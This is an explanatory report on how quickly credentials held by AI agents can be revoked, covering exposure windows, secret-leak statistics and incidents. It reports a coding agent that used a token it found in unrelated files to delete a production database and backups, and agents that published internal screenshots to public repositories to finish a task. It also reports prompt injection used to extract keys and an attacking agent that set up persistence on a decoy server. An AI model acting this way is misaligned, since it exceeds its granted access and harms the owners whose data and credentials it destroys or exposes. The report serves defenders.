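# Fast revocation of credentials held by autonomous AI agents

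## The credentials an agent holds and what revoking them means

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other services, for example by changing code in a repository or querying a database. Each service requires proof that the sender of a request is allowed to make it, which the agent provides with a credential (or secret) such as a token, a private key or an API key (a string that identifies a customer of a programming interface). Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. Owners revoke an agent's credentials when someone has stolen them or when the agent itself is doing damage. In both cases, the harm can continue for as long as the service accepts requests made with them.

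Practice is unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents' keys should be issued, updated and revoked. NIST was still taking comments in November 2026, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI).

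### A coding agent and its three credentials

A software company might use a coding agent to fix bugs and deploy the fixes. The agent holds an API key for its language model provider, a GitHub token, and a cloud token that lasts one hour. It starts two sub-agents to do parts of the job. One writes tests and receives a copy of the GitHub token. The other prepares the deployment and receives the cloud token. Both call the model with the same API key.

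The model provider issues the API key. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes its key as a static secret that the client sends with every request. Whoever creates the key chooses a lifetime of three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days, some other period or "Never", and cannot change it afterwards. A personal key also stops working when its user loses access to the organisation. A service account represents a workload rather than a person, and its key also stops working when an administrator archives the account. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to nobody and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number because the owner is billed for a thief's use of it. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announces the general release of an alternative, in which a program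 exchanges an identity token from its cloud provider for a short-lived credential, so it never handles a static key.

The second credential is a fine-grained personal access token from GitHub, which lasts up to a year or has no expiry date. GitHub lists nine types of credential that programs can use, and their lifetimes vary widely. The token that GitHub creates for an automated job lasts only as long as the job, and nobody can revoke it manually. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* compares personal access tokens to passwords and says they carry the same risks.

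A cloud provider's token service issues the cloud token. At Google Cloud, this is an OAuth 2.0 access token, which expires after one hour by default. OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited permission to use someone's account. The equivalent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can extend it to 12 hours. An agent can keep its access for longer than one token lasts by requesting new ones. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that a user can request new credentials when the old ones expire, or earlier, as long as the user still has permission to do so.

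### Issuer, verifier and bearer

All three credentials involve an issuer, the service that creates a credential and can cancel it, and a verifier, the server that decides on each request whether to accept it. GitHub plays both roles for its own tokens. In a cloud, one token service issues tokens and many other services, such as storage, databases and computing, verify them. Some verifiers check a token with the issuer each time they receive it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) points out that others read everything they need from the token itself, without contacting the issuer. These verifiers have to be notified of a revocation some other way.

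The API key and the GitHub token are bearer tokens, and so is Google's version of the cloud token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The verifier checks only that the token is genuine, current and valid for the action. A thief who copies the GitHub token from a log file can therefore read and change exactly what the coding agent can, from another computer and at the same time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that a service receiving a static API key cannot tell a legitimate call by the intended agent from one sent by a compromised machine, or from one that an attacker has tricked the agent into making.

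Some arrangements make credentials harder to steal or misuse. Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to listed network addresses. AWS clients sign each request with a secret without sending it, so AWS credentials are not strictly bearer tokens, and an eavesdropper who sees one request cannot create a new one. A thief who copies the whole set of credentials from the agent's machine can still sign requests.

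### Ways of ending an agent's access

People use "revoke", "rotate" and "kill" loosely, and the differences matter most during an incident. The table applies the terms to the coding agent.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The issuer cancels a credential before its expiry. | The agent's process continues, with all its other credentials. |
| Rotation | The owner replaces a credential with a new one and retires the old one. | The agent works on with the new credential, and the old one works until the owner retires it. |
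| Expiry | The credential stops working at a time fixed in advance. | Every holder can use it until that time, and an agent with permission to renew carries on afterwards. |
| Stopping the process | An operator shuts down the program in which the agent runs. | Every credential stays valid for a thief, or for a sub-agent in another process. |
| Kill switch | One control ends the agent's ability to act, by revoking its authority, stopping its processes or both. | Anything outside the control's reach continues, such as a copied key or a sub-agent on another system. |

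The label on a provider's button may not match these definitions. Anthropic offers "Disable", which an administrator can reverse, and "Delete", which is permanent. MITRE's *Credential Revocation*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, defines revocation as permanent deletion, so only "Delete" would count. AWS's documentation uses the term inconsistently. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes revoking them but tells the owner to change the permissions behind them as well. In both accounts, the credential remains valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions on every request, so a credential without permissions is useless. Google Cloud's *Token types* distinguishes access tokens that an owner can revoke from those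 that stay valid until they expire.

On GitHub, the effect of revoking a fine-grained token depends on who revokes it. The user who owns the token can delete it. If an organisation's owner revokes it, the token loses access to the organisation's private material but can still read what is public, and any SSH keys (long-lived keys for logging in) created with the token continue to work. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* also describes a control that lets users revoke all their own credentials at once. For the coding agent, this comes close to a kill switch within GitHub, but the agent's process would keep running, and its model key and cloud token would still work.

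### How an agent's credentials differ from a password

Most procedures for compromised accounts assume human habits, none of which agents share. A person enters a password a few times a day, memorizes it or keeps it in a password manager, and may become suspicious after noticing an unfamiliar login or a locked account.

An agent can send many requests a second, and a single request can do great damage. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found an API token with full rights at the company's hosting provider, and issued one command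 that deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and revoke the token. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The same example shows how credentials spread. Developers commonly keep keys in a plain-text settings file (".env") on their own machines. Anthropic's advice on keys demonstrates this method and warns developers to keep the file out of shared code. According to Google Cloud, a developer's workstation typically holds command-line tokens, service account keys, SSH keys, browser cookies and other credentials. An agent on that workstation may read such files, print their contents into a log, or pass them to a sub-agent. In the example, the model key exists in at least three running programs as well as the file it came from.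 Each copy works like the original, and deleting one does not disable the others.

When a thief copies an agent's key, the agent's own requests keep succeeding, so nothing prompts it to raise an alarm. The evidence appears on the bill or in the provider's usage records, where someone has to look for it. Theft is harder to spot there when agents share a key. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that a shared key obscures who used it, and the coding agent and its sub-agents share one all day. Separate keys would let the owner see which agent is behaving oddly and cut off only that one.

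### The exposure window as a sum

The exposure window runs from a credential's leak to the last request that a verifier accepts with it, or with another credential derived from it. It is the sum of five periods:

*exposure window = time to detect + time to report + time to decide + revocation window + further life of derived credentials*

Different parties control how long each step takes. Detection time depends on who is looking, which may be a company that scans public code for secrets or the owner who monitors usage records. Reporting time depends on the finder and on whether the issuer has a channel for reports. GitHub accepts anonymous reports from anyone who can supply the token's value. The owner normally decides whether to revoke, and must weigh the risk from the stolen credential against the work that revoking it would interrupt. Some issuers make that decision themselves through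 a partner programme, in which a scanner sends leaked credentials directly to them. Anthropic, for example, automatically deactivates a key once GitHub reports it in a public repository, and emails the owner.

The revocation window is the time between revoking a credential and the last request accepted with it. Its length depends on the issuer and its verifiers. Lodderstedt and colleagues require invalidation to take effect immediately, but acknowledge that it may reach some servers later than others.

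The last term arises because one credential can produce another. A refresh token, for instance, is a longer-lived credential used to obtain the short-lived access tokens that accompany requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that where an issuer cannot revoke access tokens, those already in circulation remain valid after the refresh token they came from is revoked. Revoking derived credentials can also leave the original working. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a method that blocks every session that began before a given time but does not affect requests signed with a user's long-term key. The issuer of the derived credential and the owner who configured its lifetime control this term. A thief can also influence it, most effectively by creating a new credential just before the revocation.

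An example with invented figures shows how the terms interact. Suppose the coding agent publishes its GitHub token by mistake, and the token can start automated jobs that can obtain a one-hour cloud token. A scanner finds the leak after five minutes and reports it within another minute. The owner reads the warning two hours later and revokes the GitHub token, which GitHub's servers stop accepting a minute after that. If the thief obtained a cloud token just before the cutoff, it works for 60 more minutes. The total is 5 + 1 + 120 + 1 + 60 = 187 minutes, and the wait for the owner's decision accounts for nearly two thirds of it. If GitHub revoked the token without waiting for the owner, the total would fall to 67 minutes, 60 of them due to the cloud token. If the thief had also created an SSH key that survived the revocation, the total would have no upper limit, because the key would work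 until somebody found and deleted it.

Expiry limits the total of the first four terms. A thief who copies the one-hour cloud token halfway through its life can use it for only 30 minutes, even if the owner never learns of the theft. For this reason, Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less for bearer tokens. The limit does not apply if the thief has also stolen the means of renewing the token.

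### A stolen credential and a misbehaving agent

When someone steals the coding agent's GitHub token, stopping the agent's process does not stop the thief, who is using the token from another machine. The agent itself is not compromised, so the owner needs to revoke the token, which disables every copy, and then issue a new one so the agent can resume. Rotation usually happens in the opposite order. In Anthropic's procedure for replacing a key, the owner deploys the new key, confirms that requests succeed, and then deletes the old one. This avoids an interruption, but after a theft the thief could keep using the old key until the changeover was finished, so the owner may have to revoke first and accept the interruption.

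When an agent misbehaves, by contrast, its credentials may never have left its possession, and rotating them would only give it new ones. Revoking a single access token may achieve little more, because under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a program refused for using a revoked token may request a new one and try again. The owner has to withdraw the permission to renew, stop the process, and do the same for both sub-agents. A search for leaked secrets will not detect the problem either. Surapani and colleagues list grounds for revocation that involve no theft, such as a change of model, corrupted memory and an abnormal pattern of calls, and only someone who monitors the agent's conduct will see those. They also propose a "suspended" state, separate from "retired", which keeps the agent's records intact and suits an owner who does not yet know what went wrong. At PocketOS, promptly revoking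 the credentials meant for the task would still have left the agent with the token it had found for itself.

Prompt injection falls between the two cases. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them, using its valid credentials on behalf of the attacker, who never holds a copy. The verifier receives the same kind of request as it would if the credentials had been stolen. An owner who cannot yet tell which of these has happened has reason to stop the agent and revoke its credentials at the same time, even though this may halt legitimate work.

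## How often secrets leak and how long they stay valid

The exposure window opens when outsiders can read a credential, and most of the evidence about such leaks comes from public code. Programmers save changes to a project in units called commits. Anyone can read the commits of a public GitHub repository, including old ones, so a secret written into the code (a "hardcoded" secret) remains readable after a later commit removes it.

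GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count, 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. That is 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly increase in its data, which begins in 2021. GitGuardian sells software that finds and manages leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

### How GitGuardian counts

GitGuardian scans commits with two kinds of detector. Specific detectors recognise the format of one provider's keys, such as a fixed prefix. Generic detectors look for random-looking strings in contexts that suggest a password or private key, and they raise more false alarms. The company runs a machine-learning filter over the results and estimates, from an internal evaluation, that about 99% of what passes is genuine. It excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and for the detectors most prone to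 error, it counts a secret only if its first occurrence was valid. It also reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable.

Most of the increase in leaked secrets reflects GitHub's growth. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, faster than the number of secrets, so the rate fell from nearly 16 secrets per 1,000 commits in 2024 to about 15 in 2025.

Leaked secrets for AI services grew faster than the total, rising 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. Some of this growth may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. Leaks of keys for services used alongside a model, such as search and data retrieval, grew about five times as fast as those for the main model developers. Leaked keys for Brave's web search service, for example, rose by 1,255%. An agent that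 searches the web, queries a database and reports errors may need a separate key for each service.

Many of these keys sit in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. These files list the tools an agent may use, often with the credential for each. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Some of the others may also have worked, because GitGuardian can't automatically test many kinds of credential. It partly blames the setup guides for popular tools, which tell users to put the key directly in the file, so that committing the file to a public repository publishes the key.

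### Claude Code and the baseline

GitGuardian also measured leaks in commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It identified these commits by a line naming Claude as co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of them leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

Commits with this label leaked more often, but the agent may not have been the cause, because GitGuardian compared different people working on different projects. A beginner who uses an agent to build a first app that connects to several paid services has more keys to leak and less practice at hiding them. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as others from April onward, so their leak rate per line may have been close to normal. A fairer test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without the agent.

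The evidence that Claude Code doubles the leak rate is weak. Its monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. But the users also changed as monthly commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, and a different mix of users could produce the same rise and fall. The yearly figure of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is also higher than the August peak, which is impossible if both were calculated from the same data.

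GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish. That reasoning does not apply to agents that commit code under their own accounts. GitGuardian classifies those commits separately, and the 3.2% figure does not include them.

### Private repositories, chat and developers' machines

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they believe outsiders won't see the code. Another possible reason is that a company's internal code is more likely than a hobby project to run real services that need credentials. Secrets in internal repositories are not public, but an intruder can collect them, and so can an agent with permission to read the code.

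Scanning only code misses many leaks. In 28% of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only in workplace tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing urgent faults. Only 4% of incidents involved both code and these tools. Using its own risk score, GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code alone.

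Credentials also accumulate on the machines where agents work. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025, malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tool caches. Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and test software automatically.

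### How agents leak secrets

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, or 3.1%, randomly sampled from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. The researchers first searched the skills' text and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in Claude Code on an isolated machine, supplied fake keys with unique markers, and recorded where the keys went. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times on material that contained hostile instructions. The researchers reviewed the suspicious cases by hand to confirm the leaks, and judged 437 of the 520 careless and 83 malicious.

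Logging was the main route, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills (73.5%). Programmers often print values to the screen while testing and forget to remove the command. In ordinary software, the output may stay on the machine, but agent frameworks capture it and add it to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model can then repeat a printed key to anyone who asks. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token.

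A key in a model's context has not necessarily reached an attacker, so the 3.1% is not comparable with GitGuardian's rates for public code. Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, meaning that credentials escaped while the skill was running. They did not observe thieves using those credentials. The closest equivalent to GitGuardian's 5.6% of public repositories is the 0.6% of sampled skills (107) with credentials written into their files. Skills are small, averaging about two source files each, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the hardcoded cases and suggest that coding assistants spread bad habits. They give no equivalent figure for skills without leaks, so AI assistance may be just as common in those.

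Agents may also read more than a task requires. When Claude Code reads a .env file, the contents travel to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs (eve.gd, 2026). Such files often hold live keys because many smaller services offer no test version. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables (settings the operating system passes to programs) and leaked working passwords. Users can forbid Claude Code to open particular files, but the security vendor Knostic cautions that such rules are not guaranteed to work.

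Claude Code can also store secrets in its own settings. When a user approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command word for word, including any password, in a file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1%) contained real secrets, according to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026). The risk grew with use, as one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets in old commits, shared settings and saved agent conversations. Apiiro did not try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude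 Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the program that records commits, ignores on that computer. This protection fails if someone copies the project to another machine or has already committed the file. In 539 of the affected repositories, a commit co-authored by Claude had changed the file. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, so KIberblick attributes the fault to the way Claude Code stores permissions. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the team was considering a simple scan for secrets but gave no date.

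The security company Lakera examined about 46,500 published software packages and found the same file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33 contained live credentials, or about one in 13. Experience doesn't always prevent such leaks. A security professional writing for ironPeak describes committing a settings file full of database passwords and API keys without noticing.

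Some leaks contain no text for a scanner to search. *PixelLeak*, research by another security vendor, Glow, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their coding agents. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked for screenshots of a change, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a private code review. The agents therefore created public repositories, uploaded the images there and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, where the company's own checks would not find it. Most of the images exposed general internal information, such as billing records and an internal payments console, and it is unclear how many showed a usable credential.

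An attacker can also use prompt injection to ask an agent for its keys. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 237 of the 520 affected skills performed their advertised task normally but leaked credentials when given hostile instructions. In 16 skills, the leak came from the written instructions alone, so a scanner that examines only code would have missed it.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

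Deleting a published secret does not end its exposure. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a repository). GitGuardian saw a similar problem on company servers accidentally left open to the internet. Some owners closed access within weeks, but several of the exposed credentials still worked afterwards.

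GitGuardian's best evidence on duration is a repeated test of credentials that it found in 2022 and confirmed as valid at the time. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. The share of survivors that stopped working during that year was therefore at most:

*1 − 64/70 ≈ 8.6%*

Some of the credentials that stopped working probably expired or belonged to closed accounts, so owners may have revoked even fewer. Credentials stopped working faster at first, at roughly 11% to 16% a year between 2022 and January 2025. Owners who revoke credentials seem to do so early, and a credential that still works after the first few years is likely to keep working for the next few. At the later rate of 8.6% a year, half of the remaining credentials would still work more than seven years later.

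The test covers only leaked secrets that GitGuardian could check automatically and that nobody had cancelled before the first check. Some issuers now revoke leaked keys automatically, which would keep many of those keys out of such a sample. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets carry little risk, for example because they open only a test account.

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, cites Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* for a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked in a public repository. That is a long time for a bearer token to stay exposed, but it is much shorter than the median lifetime of more than three years in GitGuardian's sample, so the two figures must describe different groups. The 94-day median may cover only secrets that owners eventually fixed, which would leave out those they never touched.

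### Why owners leave leaked keys in place

People delay revoking leaked secrets only partly because they don't know about the leak. In 2025, GitGuardian sent 2.5 million free email alerts to people whose commits contained secrets. Some recipients presumably missed or ignored the alert, but those who read it may still not know what will happen if they revoke the key.

The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes GitGuardian's products, describes why companies can be slow to deal with leaked keys. A security engineer can see that a leaked key works but cannot tell which services depend on it. The developers who might know are busy, and an alert that gives only a file path and secret type leaves them to investigate for themselves. Other knowledge is spread across the teams that manage identities, code security and the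 systems where keys are stored. In a large organisation, it may take a long time to find anyone who knows what revoking the key would break.

Replacing the key also takes work, because the same credential may appear in several repositories, in build systems and in settings that teams share with suppliers, and each copy needs updating. According to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*, these dependencies slow the response and leave the exposed access in place. Agents make replacement harder when they copy keys into new configuration files or pass them to sub-agents, because the owner must then trace more uses of the key. Keys without a personal owner, such as Anthropic's older workspace keys, can stay valid after the only person who knew their purpose has left the organization.

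Engineers have an incentive to delay revoking keys. Revoking one can cause a service failure that customers notice at once and colleagues can trace to the engineer, while a theft may never happen, or may come to light months later with no clear link to the decision to wait. GitGuardian reports that many teams choose to "do nothing" for fear of breaking something. Even after a leak, it advises replacing the key everywhere before revoking the old one.

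Owners of leaked credentials can be slow to respond even when the danger is well documented. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to the certificates that prove a website's identity. About 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025, so a thief could have impersonated the sites or intercepted their traffic. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, and they revoked all of them.

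## How soon a leaked credential is used

Many owners leave leaked credentials in place for months or years. The risk depends on how soon somebody else uses them. An attacker has to find a credential, which can take anything from seconds to years, and then try it. In recent cases, AI agents tried credentials within seconds or minutes of finding them. There is much less evidence on how long it takes to find them.

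### Amazon's decoy server

Researchers measure how quickly attackers act by planting decoys, or honeypots, which are credentials and servers with no legitimate use, so any activity on them is suspect. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors worldwide. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes results that Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, published on 3 December 2026. Amazon made one sensor look like an MCP server, with fake tools that appeared to fetch cloud credentials and run commands.

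An AI agent connected to a decoy AWS server and asked for its list of tools. It read the descriptions and, 348 milliseconds later, chose the tool that supplied credentials. Within ten seconds, it had tried the fake credentials and opened a second connection to the server. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. Some created scheduled jobs that would have preserved its access, and others listed storage areas and user accounts. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that the agent also sought API keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It tried five ways of moving test data out, switching as soon as one failed. A person had almost no part in the attempt, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026).

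This was a single visit, and other visitors may be slower. Amazon sells security services, so it had reason to publicise a striking case. The credentials were also available through a tool on the server the agent had already reached, so the ten seconds include no time spent searching for them. A test with a key planted in public code would include that search time.

Amazon's figures for its wider network come closer to measuring how quickly attackers find a target. In 2026, the median time before an attack on a flaw in AI software reached a new sensor was 107 minutes, and the fastest took 87 seconds, 林 reports. The 2024 median was 19.5 hours, about eleven times longer. These figures count attempts to exploit software flaws, not uses of leaked keys. Attackers find servers by trying network addresses and find keys by searching code, so a key on GitHub could take more or less time to find. The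 figures apply more directly to a developer who puts an unprotected agent online with a key on the same machine, and who then has perhaps two hours before the first attack.

### ARTEX and the five-minute theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for client secrets, the passwords that applications use to identify themselves to a service. Anyone who has an application's client secret can sign in as that application and do whatever it is allowed to do. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in plain language, and a language model plans the steps, runs the tools and decides what to do with each result.

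In one of these cases, the attacker's agent found a client secret in public code and used it to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from the victim's key vault, a store for passwords, keys and certificates. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives this timeline. A batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the vault's programming interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without human help. Such an error might have delayed a human attacker long enough for a defender to notice the failed requests.

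The five minutes run from the start of the search, so they exclude the time the secret had already been on GitHub. That could have been a long time, since many leaked secrets stay valid for years. The case shows that an owner who waits for signs of misuse has very little time left once an attacker finds the secret, but not that a new leak leads to theft within five minutes.

How long a new leak goes unnoticed by attackers depends largely on how many of them are searching. Suppose that *n* attackers each search GitHub once a day, at random times and independently of one another. The average wait before the first of them finds a new secret is:

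*24 hours ÷ (n + 1)*

With one attacker, the wait averages 12 hours. It falls to a little over two hours with ten attackers and to about 14 minutes with 100. Real attackers search at uneven intervals and miss some secrets, but a widely available tool can still shorten the wait by increasing the number of attackers, even if none of them searches more often.

An account called "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on GitHub in August 2026. The developer, whom press reports identify as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, later removed it and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The FBI reported more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November, in an alert reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI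 warning* (2026), but nobody knows how many of them search for leaked secrets.

Attackers can search for secrets without ARTEX. GitGuardian counted roughly 45 such attack frameworks, including variants, and only four had a secret scanner connected to the agent. Its researchers then gave an ARTEX build without a scanner a simulated repository containing nine credentials, spread across configuration files, old commits and side branches. Some prompts asked the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for a general security assessment. GitGuardian concluded that ordinary abilities, such as running commands and fetching web pages, are enough to search for secrets, Help Net Security reports.

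Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that used ARTEX to speed up work they already did. The FBI says ARTEX also lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. Both could be true, and both would shorten the time before someone uses a newly leaked secret, because experienced groups could search more often and newcomers would add to the number of people searching.

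The alert, dated 13 November, also says that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This isn't directly comparable with the five-minute figure, because an attacker without a credential has to find a weakness and then gain greater rights, while the holder of a working client secret starts with all the rights of the application. The word "some" also suggests that three hours describes the quicker intrusions rather than a typical one.

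A single secret can expose more than one organisation. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, attackers at one network address used leaked but still valid application credentials to sign in to the accounts of other organisations connected to the applications. In one case they stole further credentials, copied data from key vaults and storage, and misused the victim's AI services. The FBI lists another ARTEX campaign, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations. Trying a credential in so many places would once have taken a lot of work, but an agent can do it routinely, before the supplier that leaked the credential has worked out which customers to warn.

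### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) traces the theft to a researcher who was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The program that controlled the agents was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written it from informal instructions. A fault in the program silently disabled the login, so anyone could reach the agents for several days.

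METR suspects that the attacker found the server through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A new site appears in these lists soon after it obtains a certificate, and a name that mentions agents or language models suggests that the site may hold a valuable key. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key. Scanners that search public code would have missed this leak because the key had never appeared in public code.

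The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to keep access. Over the next three weeks, the stolen API key was used to consume model credits worth about $600,000. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that this figure is the credits' commercial value, not a cash loss, because the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

Nobody noticed for three weeks because heavy use was normal at METR. Its evaluations consume large amounts of model output, and staff were used to odd errors, including many spurious warnings that they had exceeded a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given period). The internal usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for this reason. Because the key used free credits, METR had no growing bill to alert it and, at the time, no way to set a spending limit.

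Staff eventually realised that the increase in use did not come from any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's server. METR revoked all the researcher's access, shut down the server after preserving a copy for investigation, and replaced every credential on it. It also wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the AI company. If METR had kept the server running and replaced only the API key on it, the thief could have used the SSH key to log in and copy the new API key.

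METR then tightened its rules on keeping its credentials and data on outside machines, and introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an application online. It added spending alerts to keys where possible, began monitoring for unusual key use, and worked to remove the false alarms that had led staff to ignore warnings. It also shortened credentials' lifetimes and reduced their permissions. The new alerts address the failure that cost the most, because they can reveal a theft even when nobody knows how the key leaked. Their thresholds will still need to be set carefully, because METR's legitimate use rises and falls so sharply.

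The theft of a different key could have done more damage. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, separate from its keys for public models, and the researcher had no access to them. With one of those keys, a thief could have used an unreleased model within minutes, and revoking the key later would not have undone that. METR believes a second group of attackers may have wanted such access. In May 2026, that group used agents to probe METR's public systems, guess logins and scan newly launched services. After a tip-off, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It found no sign that the attackers had reached private data.

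### Two patterns of harm

The thief in the METR case spent the victim's credits, while the agent in Microsoft's case copied the victim's secrets. Faster revocation reduces the total spent, which grows for as long as the credential works, but it may do little to limit copying, which may be over within minutes.

Spending is easy to calculate. Three weeks is 504 hours, so METR's average loss was:

*$600,000 ÷ 504 hours ≈ $1,190 an hour*

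If the provider had continued to accept the key for 16 minutes after METR revoked it, a delay that researchers have measured elsewhere, the extra cost would have been about $320, or roughly one two-thousandth of the total. The thief's rate of use probably varied, but even at ten times the average, those 16 minutes would have cost about $3,200. Noticing the theft after one day instead of 21 would have saved about $571,000. For this kind of theft, detection time is by far the most important part of the exposure window.

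A small development company in Mexico, which normally spent about $180 a month, lost money even faster. In February 2026 someone used its Google Cloud key to run Gemini models, adding $82,314 to its bill in about 48 hours, or roughly $1,715 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company denied knowingly exposing the key. Google held that customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials, and had not reduced the bill when the article appeared in March.

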